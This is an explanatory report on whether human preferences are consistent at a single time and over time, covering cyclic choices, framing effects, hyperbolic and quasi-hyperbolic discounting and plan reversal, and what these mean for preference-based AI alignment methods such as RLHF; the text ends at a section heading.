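# Human Preferences over Time: Their Consistency, Their Aggregation and AI Value Alignment

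## What does it mean for preferences to be inconsistent at a time or across time?

A preference is a person's comparative judgment that one option is better than another, worse than it, or just as good. Economists explain choices by preferences, and some philosophers define a person's welfare by them. In artificial intelligence, preferences serve as a target for value alignment, the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human values or preferences. This work mostly begins with records of which of two things people would rather have. The target can be faulty because preferences can be inconsistent, either at one time or across time. A person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A at the same moment. A person may also decide on Sunday evening to go running at seven on Monday, and then at seven prefer to stay in bed. The runner's preferences may be consistent on each day and conflict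 only across the two days.

### Rankings, utility functions and reward functions

The textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates perfectly ordered preferences with the example of Jill, who ranks her options on lined paper. She writes better options higher up and puts options on the same line if she is indifferent between them. She can finish the list only if her preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Without it, some option would have no place on the list. Transitivity means that if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she also finds A at least as good as C. Without it, some option would need to be in two places. Jill can then number the lines however she likes, as long as higher lines get higher numbers, and those numbers are a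 utility function. Utility in this sense marks an option's position on the list, and is not pleasure or something people pursue.

Numbers of this kind give only the order of the options, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 describe the same ranking. Measuring strength of preference takes more information, usually from choices between gambles. If Jill is indifferent between a sure apple and a coin toss for a banana or nothing, the apple's utility for her is halfway between that of nothing and that of the banana. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey a few further axioms has a utility function in which the relative sizes of such differences are meaningful. Alignment researchers generally have this kind of utility function in mind, with differences that represent strength of preference.

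People seldom have a complete ranking of their options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences notes that people often make everyday choices without one. A diner who knows the soup is the best dish on the menu doesn't need to rank the others. This gap is less serious than a cycle because the diner can rank the other dishes later without giving up any preference, whereas someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must give up at least one of those preferences to form a ranking.

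A reward function is the numerical score for states and actions that developers train an AI system to maximise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a prominent method for fitting chatbots to human wishes, people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward function to the comparisons, and training then pushes the system towards responses that score highly. The fitting needs a theory of how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person picks x over y depends on the gap between their scores:

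$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x) - r(y))}}$$

A gap of zero gives even odds, a gap of one gives 73% and a gap of three gives 95%. The score r does not depend on time, so the same r has to represent what the person wanted in March and what they want in November. Most newer methods keep this feature. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) lists five, including direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model, and notes that they change the fitting procedure but keep the single reward.

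The assumption has several sources. One is economics, where theorists commonly treat preferences as known and fixed before anyone chooses, as the textbook chapter explains. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace much of alignment research to this tradition and call the resulting outlook "preferentist". Another source is the formal set-up of reinforcement learning, in which the system maximises a single reward function. If there were two reward functions and they disagreed, "the best policy" would have no settled meaning. A third is the kind of data used. In the situation that *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* analyses, each label comes from a person who never appears again, so no amount of such data could show that someone's preferences had changed. The assumption also does little harm over short periods. People's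 standards for a correct sum, for example, don't change during an afternoon of labelling, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the assumption reasonable for systems that deal with people only briefly.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. They also note the widely recognised problem that fine-tuning methods treat preferences as "homogeneous and static". Preferences are treated as homogeneous in that one reward function often covers everyone who supplied labels. Even a separate fixed function for each person would improve on this common practice.

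A single reward function would misdescribe a person whose preferences change. Suppose someone picks x over y a hundred times in spring and y over x a hundred times in autumn. The single reward function that best fits all two hundred choices gives x and y equal scores. It describes someone indifferent between the two, although the person had a clear preference in each season. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system tied closely to people's historical preferences drifts out of alignment as their world changes, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

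### The same options at different dates

In this report, a "self" is a person as they are at one time, with the preferences they hold then. The word is shorthand and does not imply that a person is really many people. Preferences are inconsistent at a time if one self's preferences cannot all fit a single ranking. A person's preferences are inconsistent across time if the person prefers x to y at time t and y to x at another time t′, where x and y are the same fully described and dated outcomes on both occasions.

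Most mistakes in applying this definition concern the word "same". In the textbook chapter's example, a person has no preference between coffee and beer until they know the hour, the food and the weather. Coffee at seven in the morning with cereal is a different option from coffee on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn, so someone who wants coffee in the morning and beer in the afternoon has not changed their mind.

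The mistake is easier to make when preferences involve time. Schwarz's *Time consistency and stationarity* describes someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but not wine every day. They had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, so they want wine today. They also know they will have wine on day nine from now, so they would rather have none on day ten. Whether they want "wine today" changes from day to day, but their selves at different times agree about any given day. Both today and on day ten, for example, they want no wine on day ten.

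Researchers often test patience by asking whether someone would take $100 today or $110 tomorrow, and then whether they would take $100 in thirty days or $110 in thirty-one. Someone may choose the $100 today yet prefer to wait the extra day a month from now. Economists call this a failure of stationarity, the property that adding an equal delay to both options leaves the preference unchanged. The two answers don't conflict, because the person gives both at the same time and each is about different dated sums. A conflict arises only if, when day thirty arrives, the person wants the $100 after all. The experiments in *Time Consistency* tested stationarity separately from whether earlier and later preferences agreed, and many subjects satisfied one condition but not the other.

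R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher, distinguished preferences by when a person has them and what time they concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* defines a now-for-now preference as a present preference about the present, a now-for-then preference as a present preference about a later moment, and a then-for-then preference as one the person will have at that later moment about that moment. Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences* gives three everyday examples. A patient prefers now that the doctor tell the truth at tomorrow's appointment. A gambler wishes now that they hadn't spent money on the lottery yesterday, which shows that preferences can also concern the past. And someone wants now to give money to Oxfam later, even if by then, for selfish reasons, they would rather keep it. This last example is a simple case of conflict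 across time, because the person's now-for-then and then-for-then preferences about the same moment are opposed.

Hare's remedy is a requirement that people should have an overriding preference now for maximising the satisfaction of their now-for-now and then-for-then preferences (quoted in Hajdin, 1990, *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*). Under this requirement, Sunday's resolution to run has no weight of its own against Monday's wish to sleep. Hajdin remarks that the requirement can easily look ad hoc. It is a substantive view about which self to favour, and the time labels don't imply it.

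### Five kinds of apparent change

Much of what looks like a change of mind involves no conflict between preferences. A person wants a sandwich before lunch and no longer wants it an hour later. If asked at noon whether they would want a second lunch at two o'clock, on a full stomach, they would say no, and at two they would still say no. Their circumstances changed, but one stable ranking covers both times. Eating can also involve real conflict, which may be hard to detect from behavior. Someone who diets, binges and fasts by turns may leave a log of meals much like that of someone who eats modestly on weekdays and happily feasts on Sundays, and a reader could not tell the two apart from the log alone.

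New information works in a similar way. A man prefers the fish restaurant on the corner until he hears that it failed a hygiene inspection. He still wants what he wanted before, a good meal that won't make him ill, and he would have switched earlier if he had known. Rønnow-Rasmussen's gambler may be another example. If she regrets buying the ticket only because it lost, she would have kept her money had she known the winning numbers. Cases like these lend appeal to idealised preferences, the ones a person would have with full information, clear reasoning and time to reflect. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, contrasts such preferences with those that people reveal by their choices, which alignment methods mostly use. It can be hard to tell the effect of new information from a change in values. Someone who gives up meat after visiting a slaughterhouse may have learned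 facts relevant to what they already cared about, or may have gained a new concern.

Answers can also vary by chance while the underlying preference stays the same. Someone choosing between two shades of white for a kitchen might pick the warmer one on Monday and the cooler one on Thursday. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person whose utilities never change, and who values the warmer shade one unit more, will still give different answers on two independent occasions about 39% of the time. This is a measurement problem, and the solution is to ask more often. If the person picks the warmer shade on about 73% of occasions in spring and again in autumn, the answers are noisy but the preference is steady. If the share falls to 20% in autumn, the preference has changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises this problem for moral judgments, where a system may learn from only a single session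 of answers, and recommends following the same people over time. People also tend to take longer to choose between options they value almost equally, so response times give some evidence of how strong a preference is.

The Monday runner is another matter. Nothing came to light overnight. Sunday's self knew that the alarm would be unwelcome and preferred the run even so. Writing the sleepiness into the description does not help: both selves can compare "run at seven while sleepy" with "stay in bed at seven while sleepy", and they rank them in opposite orders. This is plan reversal, choosing when the moment comes against what one earlier preferred for that moment, with no new information. Oddly, the person's general attitudes may never have altered. If somebody always favours comfort when the effort is immediate and always favours effort when it is some days off, that one pair of attitudes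 yields both Sunday's answer and Monday's. Only the date moved. (Whether such reversals occur depends on the pattern of a person's discounting, that is, on how they value outcomes less the further off they lie.)

A runner who skips her Monday morning run may wish by noon that she had gone, but a change in basic values goes deeper, and the old preference isn't expected to return. Suppose a woman of twenty hopes to spend her forties reporting from war zones and thinks a settled life in a small town would waste them, but at forty-five she wants the small town. She has learned a good deal in between, but none of it would have changed her mind at twenty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this genuine value change, and list drift, deliberate effort and personal transformation among its causes. They argue that in such cases the later preferences are neither better informed nor more rational than the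 earlier ones.

A sceptic could still explain away every conflict by dividing the options more finely. The textbook chapter gives the example of Jack, who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as different options, the cycle disappears. The same move works across time. If "bed, as judged on Sunday" and "bed, as judged on Monday" are different outcomes, no two selves ever rank the same thing. But then no set of preferences could ever count as inconsistent. To avoid this, the chapter uses a test from the philosopher John Broome, who would distinguish outcomes only where they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A difference in hunger passes this test, but on most views the day on which someone judges a Monday morning in bed does not. The test relies on a view of what it is reasonable to care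 about, so behaviour alone cannot settle which changes are real conflicts.

Inconsistent preferences pose a practical problem for AI systems. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. Her illness may have passed, or a doctor may have told her that diet was never the cause. She may be wavering and about to ask for a salad, or she may be doing what she set the assistant up to prevent. Or she may now care less about a long life and more about enjoyable meals. Her two requests are worded the same in all five cases, so the assistant needs some idea of which case applies to serve her well.

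### Why the two inconsistencies pose different problems

When a person's preferences at a single time are inconsistent, they don't form a ranking that a helper could follow. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a utility function representing those preferences would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. A helper also can't pick the best of the three, because for each option there is another the person prefers. How often real people have cyclic preferences is a question for experiments.

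A person's preferences can be inconsistent across time even if each self is coherent. Sunday's runner and Monday's each have a utility function. A helper who knows both has two good rankings and must decide which self to serve or how to combine them. Combining rankings has known pitfalls, which Kenneth Arrow's theorem made famous in the case of voters. Carroll and colleagues ask which of a person's changing preferences, or which aggregate of them, an AI system should optimise. Preferences can also be inconsistent at a time but consistent across time. If a person had the same cyclic preferences every day for life, no self would disagree with another, but none would have a ranking.

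Observers can confuse inconsistency at a time with inconsistency across time, because answering questions takes time. Someone who chooses A over B at ten o'clock, B over C at five past and C over A at ten past may have had circular preferences throughout, or may have had a coherent ranking at each moment that changed between choices. An experimenter who reports a cycle is assuming that the subject's preferences did not change during the session. That assumption is usually safe over ten minutes, but not over the several years covered by an AI assistant's log of one person's requests, which can contain a cycle even if the person's preferences were coherent every day.

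## Are a person's preferences consistent at a single time?

A person's preferences at a single time are mostly consistent, but experimenters can build sets of options over which some people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The psychologist Amos Tversky did this in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) with five gambles, each of which paid a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average value |
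|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Subjects saw the prizes as numbers but the chances of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chances hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore those differences between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. He expected the same people to choose e over a, because the difference in chances between those two gambles is too large to ignore.

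Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who leaned this way. In five weekly sessions, they chose between the gambles in each pair a total of 20 times. He mixed in other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier answers. The first subject chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. For six of the eight, the choices they made most often formed a cycle among at least some of the gambles, always in the direction he had predicted.

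One subject said in an interview that he took the higher payoff when two gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. He didn't think this could lead to a cycle, though he wasn't sure. The rule sounds sensible. Tversky compares it to the rule of an employer who cares most about intelligence but distrusts small differences in test scores. The employer hires the brighter candidate if the scores differ by more than three points, and the more experienced one otherwise. If three candidates score 120, 122 and 124, and the lower scorers have more experience, this employer prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

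Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce preference cycles reliably, and did not claim that they are common. The cycles also depended on how far apart the gambles were. When he gave 36 other students the same five gambles, 13 met his screening criterion, but only six did when he doubled the steps in probability.

### A ranking that varies from trial to trial

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that majority choices are the wrong evidence for judging whether a person's preferences are transitive. It imagines a professor who meets a student three times a week and, when offered two meeting places, always picks the one closer to where she has just taught. On Mondays the alumni center is nearest, then the library, then the coffee shop. On Wednesdays the order is library, coffee shop, alumni center, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni center,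 library. Over a term she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, although she followed a ranking on every occasion.

The same can happen when researchers pool different people's choices. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) finds a cycle among Fruit Snacks, M&M's and KitKat in the combined choices of 31 people, and shows that people with different rankings could produce it if each chose their preferred snack 87% of the time.

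Even a ranking that varies from trial to trial limits the percentages. Any one ranking can agree with at most four of the five choices in the cycle a over b, b over c, c over d, d over e, e over a. So if a person follows some ranking on every trial, the five percentages cannot add up to more than 400. Those of Tversky's first subject add up to 410, an excess that chance could easily produce with 20 trials per pair. Regenwetter and colleagues ran a formal test of this kind on every set of three gambles and found a statistically significant violation in only one of Tversky's eight subjects, even though he had selected them for their tendency to cycle. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting sets of choices violated the limits significantly, and both came from the same person.

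However, passing this test is weak evidence that a person has a ranking. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, describes a person who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X a third of the time, has the opposite cycle another third of the time, and ranks the options X, Y, Z the rest of the time. This person's preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time, but they pass the test. Someone with a single fixed ranking can also fail the test if they make more mistakes on one pair than on the others. The percentages for each pair are therefore not enough to determine whether a person's preferences are cyclic.

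### Telling cycles from noise and change

A ranked list cannot contain a cycle, so experimenters ask about one pair at a time. A cycle in the answers may then come from cyclic preferences, from preferences that changed between questions, or from mistakes in answering. To tell these apart, experimenters have to repeat each question soon enough that the preference has presumably not changed, which measures the mistakes. They must then repeat the whole set later, which measures change, and keep each sitting's answers together instead of averaging the answers for each pair across sittings.

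Birnbaum's experiment did all of this. His gambles paid according to the colour of a marble drawn from an urn with equal numbers of red, white and blue. In one set, X paid $15 on red, $15 on white and $3 on blue, Y paid $10 whatever the colour, and Z paid $27, $5 and $5. X pays more than Y on two of the three colours, Y pays more than Z on two, and Z pays more than X on two. Anyone who always picks the gamble that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Butler and Pogrebna had designed lotteries of this type and reported in *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018) that cycles could be the most common pattern of choice among them.

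Participants faced every choice twice in each of 30 short sessions. If a person errs with probability e on each answer, two answers to the same question will disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so disagreement on 18% of questions implies an error rate of 10%. After accounting for these errors, 7 of the 22 people whose data Birnbaum analysed showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their preferences had changed. These changes happened quickly, as all 30 sessions took less than two hours. One student began by mostly favouring the safer gambles in two of the four sets, which is a consistent ranking, but made perfectly cyclic choices in all four sets during the last eight sessions. This student's choice percentages would have passed the test that Regenwetter and colleagues used.

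These figures are weak evidence of how common cycles are in ordinary life, because Birnbaum picked gambles that had produced many cycles before. Even with these gambles, the most frequent pattern for 20 of the 22 was a proper ranking.

Response times offer another way to identify slips, which should tend to be slow because they are most likely when a preference is weak. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) count a preference for x over y as established only if the person chose x at least as often as y within every possible time limit. They applied this standard to two earlier experiments, with 60 and 30 subjects. When every preference around a loop of gambles was established, the preferences formed a cycle in 19% of cases on average in one experiment and 14% in the other.

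They argue that a varying ranking cannot explain these cycles either. If a person has some utility function on each trial, the gaps u(a) − u(b), u(b) − u(c) and u(c) − u(a) add up to zero every time, and so do their averages over many trials. The three averages therefore cannot all be positive, which the cycle would require. This inference assumes that strength of preference affects decision speed in the same way throughout the experiment. Given that assumption, this is the best evidence so far that some people's preferences really are cyclic, though only in a minority of the comparisons designed to reveal cycles.

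### Wording and missing preferences

Besides forming cycles, a person's preferences can change with the wording of a choice. In a 1981 experiment, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When the outcomes were described as lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When another group was given the same choice in terms of deaths, only 22% preferred the programme under which 400 would certainly die. The outcomes are identical under both wordings, and by Broome's test a difference in wording gives no reason to prefer one to the other. A person might have a consistent ranking under each wording and still have no single ranking that covers both.

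Preferences can also differ between choosing and pricing, as when someone picks the safer of two gambles but puts a higher value on the riskier one. Noise in people's answers may explain some of these differences. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) covers 323 experiments of this kind and tests whether noisy answers from stable preferences could have produced the gap, whereas the traditional test was based on the assumption that the two methods should agree.

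Sometimes a person has no preference to report. Birnbaum recounts an old example of someone who is torn between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome and would pick each half the time. They would always take the Rome trip with an extra dollar over the Rome trip without it, but they are still torn between Rome with the dollar and Paris. If they had been indifferent between the two cities, the dollar should have made them choose Rome. A natural reading is that they have not ranked Paris against Rome. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this pattern. If someone takes Rome plus a dollar over Rome alone 99% of the time, and is evenly split between Rome alone and Paris, the model predicts that they will take Rome plus a dollar over Paris 99% of the time.

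People who compare chatbot responses for training usually have to pick one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that someone forced to choose between options they cannot compare may choose at random, and so choose differently the next time. A reasonable person with a gap in their preferences then appears irrational to the system learning from their choices.

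### Several values in one person

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) explain how such gaps might arise. They use "internal pluralism" to mean that a person judges by several priorities, each of which has authority for them and would give a complete ranking by itself. Their running example is a rule for deciding whom a runaway trolley should spare. Someone may want the rule to save as many people as possible, protect their own family, and avoid putting a disproportionate share of the harm on any protected group.

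When a person compares two options, the model adds up the support for each option separately, weighting each priority by its importance. Suppose the support is 0.45 for one option and 0.40 for the other when the choice is between a thousand strangers and the person's mother, and 0.02 and 0.01 when it is between hitting an old sandwich and hitting a plastic bag. The person is torn in the first choice and doesn't care about the second, but a method that records only the difference in support would treat both as near ties. Flanigan and Si call these states conflict and indifference, and forced answers hide both. They cite studies, including some on who should receive a donated kidney, in which people found such comparisons difficult or gave unstable answers.

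Pairwise questions can also miss a priority completely. For example, a person may want a scarce treatment to go equally often to patients from two towns. Asked whether it should go to a given patient from the north town or a similar one from the south, they have no answer, because it depends on who else gets treated. They may pick each town about half the time. A system could conclude that the town doesn't matter to them and settle on a rule that always favours the north, which is what they wanted to prevent. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this sort cannot be detected from any number of answers about single cases, even if the learner knows in advance that such priorities may exist. They propose asking people about their priorities directly.

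A simpler remedy for conflict and indifference is to let people say that they cannot decide. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, this considerably reduced the number of questions a learner needed. The simulated people followed the model, so how much real users would gain is still unknown.

### The money pump

Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) report that most theorists, though not all, take the "money pump" to show that violating transitivity, as cyclic preferences do, is irrational. Suppose Ana prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what she has for something she prefers. She starts with A, and a dealer gives her C for A and $1, then B for C and $1, then A for B and $1. Ana has A again and is $3 poorer. Few real people would go ten rounds and lose $30. But even in one round, trades that each looked like an improvement to Ana leave her worse off by her own standards, since she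 would rather have A and the $3 than A alone.

A common objection is that Ana can foresee the later trades. If she knows the dealer will make only these three offers, she knows that once she has B she will pay to trade it for A. Trading C for B would therefore leave her with A, and she prefers C to A, so she stops after the first trade. She has paid $1 for something she wanted more, so the money pump fails.

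Defenders of the argument reply with a sequence of offers that can exploit even people who look ahead. The dealer first offers to go away for $1. If Ana refuses, he will offer to swap her A for B, and if she refuses that too, for C. Both swaps are free. Ana works backwards. She would accept C for A, so turning down B means getting C. She prefers B to C, so she would accept B. Refusing to pay therefore means ending up with B, and she would rather have A and $1 less. So she pays $1 to keep A, which she could have kept for nothing by turning down every offer. The reply assumes that Ana can't resolve to refuse everything and stick to it. It also applies only to preferences she holds at the same time. Exploiting a person whose values change over the years raises separate questions.

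### What a learned utility function adds

No utility function fits cyclic preferences, but training on them still produces one. Suppose someone chooses A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% of the time and C over A 60% of the time, and a developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of each comparison. The best fit ranks A first and C last, and predicts that the person will choose A over C about 60% of the time. This reverses the weakest of the three preferences, which may be sensible, but the developer hasn't asked whether the person would rather give up one of the others. If all three rates were 75%, the best fit would give A, B and C equal scores, as if the person were indifferent among them.

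A developer could avoid this by scoring pairs of options instead of single options, as Alós-Ferrer and colleagues do in their analysis. The scores would then record the cycle, but the system would have no best option to aim for. Where preferences are missing, the fitted function adds a comparison that the person never made, and where preferences depend on wording, it reflects whichever wording the developer happened to use.

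How much these additions matter depends on the options. Tversky's five gambles differ in average value by at most 37 cents, and the most frequent cycles that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found came from chains of small trade-offs, so a system that picks the wrong gamble does little harm. But priorities can conflict where the stakes are highest, as with the mother and the thousand strangers. A system trained on forced answers to such questions would have a definite score for each side and no sign that the person was torn. Benavoli and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that a system assisting an imperfectly rational person will stay under that person's supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what they want.

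## Do people reverse their plans as rewards draw near?

Many people reverse their plans as rewards draw near, though usually only slightly, and more over work and food than over money. Someone who plans on Monday to do an hour of dull work on Friday will often, when Friday comes, put a little of it off until the following week. Economists usually explain these reversals by discounting, though only some patterns of discounting produce them.

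### Three ways to discount the future

The standard model in economics is exponential discounting. An outcome with utility u that is t days away has a present value of

$$V = \delta^{t} u$$

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, every extra day of waiting takes away a tenth of the remaining value. Under hyperbolic discounting, the present value is instead

$$V = \frac{u}{1 + kt}$$

where a higher k means more impatience. Here the first days of waiting cost proportionally more than later ones. If k is 1, waiting one day halves the value of a reward, but waiting eleven days instead of ten lowers it by only a twelfth.

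Suppose Maya discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day and, for simplicity, that her utility equals the dollar amount. She can have either $50 or $80 two days later. If the $50 is available now, it is worth 50 to her and the $80 is worth 80/3, or about 26.7, so she takes the $50. If both payments are delayed by ten days, the $50 is worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the $80 is worth 80/13, or about 6.2, so she plans to wait for the $80. As the dates approach, she switches to the $50 when it is two and a third days away, even though the payments haven't changed and she has learned nothing new.

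An exponential discounter never switches like this. When the $50 is t days away, the two payments are worth 50δ^t and 80δ^(t+2), and the ratio of the later payment's value to the sooner one's is

$$\frac{80\,\delta^{t+2}}{50\,\delta^{t}} = 1.6\,\delta^{2}$$

The delay t cancels out, so the person's choice doesn't depend on how near the $50 is. With δ = 0.9 the ratio is about 1.3, and the person waits for the $80. With δ = 0.7 it is about 0.78, and the person prefers the $50.

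The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that people who keep reconsidering their plans will generally stick to them only if they discount exponentially. In the 1970s the psychologist George Ainslie used hyperbolic curves to explain why both pigeons and people take small immediate rewards that they would have passed up from a distance. In 1997 David Laibson brought into mainstream economics a simpler formula that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had used in 1968. This is quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting, which Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, describe as the most widely used model of present bias. A person values a stream of utilities, starting with u₀ now, at

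$$U = u_0 + \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta^{t} u_t$$

The factor β applies equally to everything that is not immediate. If β is 1, the formula is ordinary exponential discounting, and if β is below 1, the person has a present bias. Take Maya's choice again with β = 0.6 and δ = 1. When the $50 is immediate, she compares 50 with 48 and takes it. At any earlier time she compares 30 with 48 and plans to wait. With β = 0.9 she would compare 50 with 72 and wait even when the $50 was in front of her. A mild present bias therefore reverses only fairly close choices. (Someone who adds up several goals, and discounts each exponentially at a different rate, can also reverse their plans.)

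### What a single session cannot show

Maya's reversal also depends on the assumption that she uses the same formula on both days. Yoram Halevy's *Time Consistency* makes this assumption explicit by comparing a person's answers to three questions.

| Question | When the researcher asks | Sooner payment | Later payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's choice | Today | $100 today | A sum one week from today |
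| Advance plan | Today | $100 in four weeks | A sum in five weeks |
| Later choice | Four weeks from today | $100 that day | A sum one week after that |

For each question, the researcher finds the smallest later sum for which the person would wait. A person's preferences are stationary if today's choice and the advance plan give the same sum. They are time invariant if today's choice and the later choice give the same sum, so that the person is as impatient in four weeks as they are now. They are time consistent if the advance plan and the later choice give the same sum. Any two of these equalities imply the third.

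Researchers have to go back to the same people to test time consistency, because only this test compares what a person planned for a date with what they chose when it arrived. In a single session, researchers can compare only today's choice with the advance plan. To infer a future reversal from a difference between the two, they must assume time invariance, which may be false if, for example, a student who is patient today is short of cash in four weeks.

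Halevy put all three questions to 117 first-year students at the University of British Columbia, with later payments of $99 to $110. He paid some of them according to their $100 choices and the rest according to a $10 version. In week four, 48% gave exactly the answer they had planned, and 60% came within $1 of it. In a second experiment, 59 students didn't know in advance that they would choose again, and 42% matched their plan exactly while 56% came within $1. On average, students in the main experiment had planned to wait a week for at least $104.21, and when the time came they wanted at least $104.92, a 71-cent difference that chance could explain.

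Researchers using only a single session would have misjudged 40 of the 117 students. Twenty-five gave matching answers on the first day but later departed from their plan. The other 15 gave different answers on the first day, which many researchers would have read as a sign that they would reverse their plan, but they kept to it exactly. Of the 61 students who departed from their plan, 37 became less patient and 24 became more patient, a split that could be due to chance, so there was no clear general shift toward impatience.

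### Money and effort

Money may be a poor test of present bias, because people needn't spend it when they receive it. Someone can take $100 today and spend it next month, or choose a payment next week and borrow to spend today. Their choices may then reflect their bank balance more than their patience. Work is different because people feel the effort when they do it.

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, tested the same people on choices about money and choices about work. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks and based their main analysis on 80 of them. The work was transcribing blurry Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris, and everyone who finished received $100 at the end, regardless of when they did the work. In week one, participants divided tasks between weeks two and three. In week two, they divided them again without seeing their earlier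 answers. They then had to carry out one of the divisions, chosen at random. Everyone did ten tasks of each kind before deciding, so they knew how tedious the work was.

In advance, participants assigned an average of 26.59 tasks to week two. When week two came, they assigned 24.12, about 9% fewer, and the corresponding estimate of β was 0.89. When the same people divided $20 between two dates three weeks apart, they took only 47 cents more at the sooner date once it had arrived, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimates of β for money were 0.97 and 0.99. By the researchers' cut-off, 56% of people were present-biased about effort and 33% about money, while 29% and 17%, respectively, had the opposite bias. Noise alone should have produced about as many people with one bias as with the other. People who were more present-biased about effort were not noticeably more so about money,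 which counts against treating present bias as a fixed trait of a person.

Larger collections of evidence mostly show the same contrast between money and effort. Imai and colleagues gathered 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used this method of dividing a budget between dates. One of their models gives an average of 0.98 for money, which is not reliably different from 1, and the averages for effort are 0.88 and 0.91. They also found that less precise studies tended to report more present bias, which may mean researchers left some contrary results unpublished. Their three corrections for this give β values for effort of 0.90, 0.93 and 0.99, the last of which would leave almost no bias.

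In *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025) covered 86 studies of several designs. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. The bias was weaker for effort than for goods such as food. They found no sign of selective reporting for rewards other than money. If δ is 1, a person with a β of 0.94 would take $50 now over any later sum up to about $53, although in advance they would have waited for anything over $50. With a β of 0.75, the later sum would have to exceed about $67. But many of the estimates for money come from single sessions, so they measure plan reversal only if time invariance holds.

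The weak result for money may not apply to people who have little money. Cheung, Tymula and Wang also ran an experiment over several dates with 697 low-income high school students in China, and found strong present bias for both money and food. The students' answers predicted their drinking and their school results. One possible explanation is that people who cannot easily save or borrow spend money soon after they get it, so they treat the timing of a payment much like the timing of a meal.

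Newer experiments suggest that the usual estimates may understate present bias over effort. In *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked online participants to choose how many transcription tasks to do on each of three days, at various wages. The 80 people in the main analysis chose 14% more tasks for a future day than for the day on which they were choosing, which corresponds to a β of between 0.70 and 0.79. The group showed no clear bias over money, with 41 people leaning towards the present and 39 away from it.

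Making the choice certain to count made a larger difference. Experimenters usually ask people for many choices and carry out one at random, so each has perhaps a 10% chance of counting. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, had online workers split 360 small counting tasks between two Wednesdays, deciding first on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday. When each choice had a 10% chance of counting, he estimated β at 0.90, close to earlier results. When workers knew on the first Wednesday that their choice would certainly count, the estimate was 0.28. This estimate is imprecise, but even the top of its 95% range, about 0.65, is far below 0.90. Reddinger describes a similar pattern in an older experiment with hypothetical money, where 82% of people preferred $50 at once to $55 in four weeks, but only 39% did when each payment had an even chance of never arriving. If certainty matters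 this much, the standard method has understated how far people depart from their plans in daily life, where their choices usually take effect.

### Reversal or new information?

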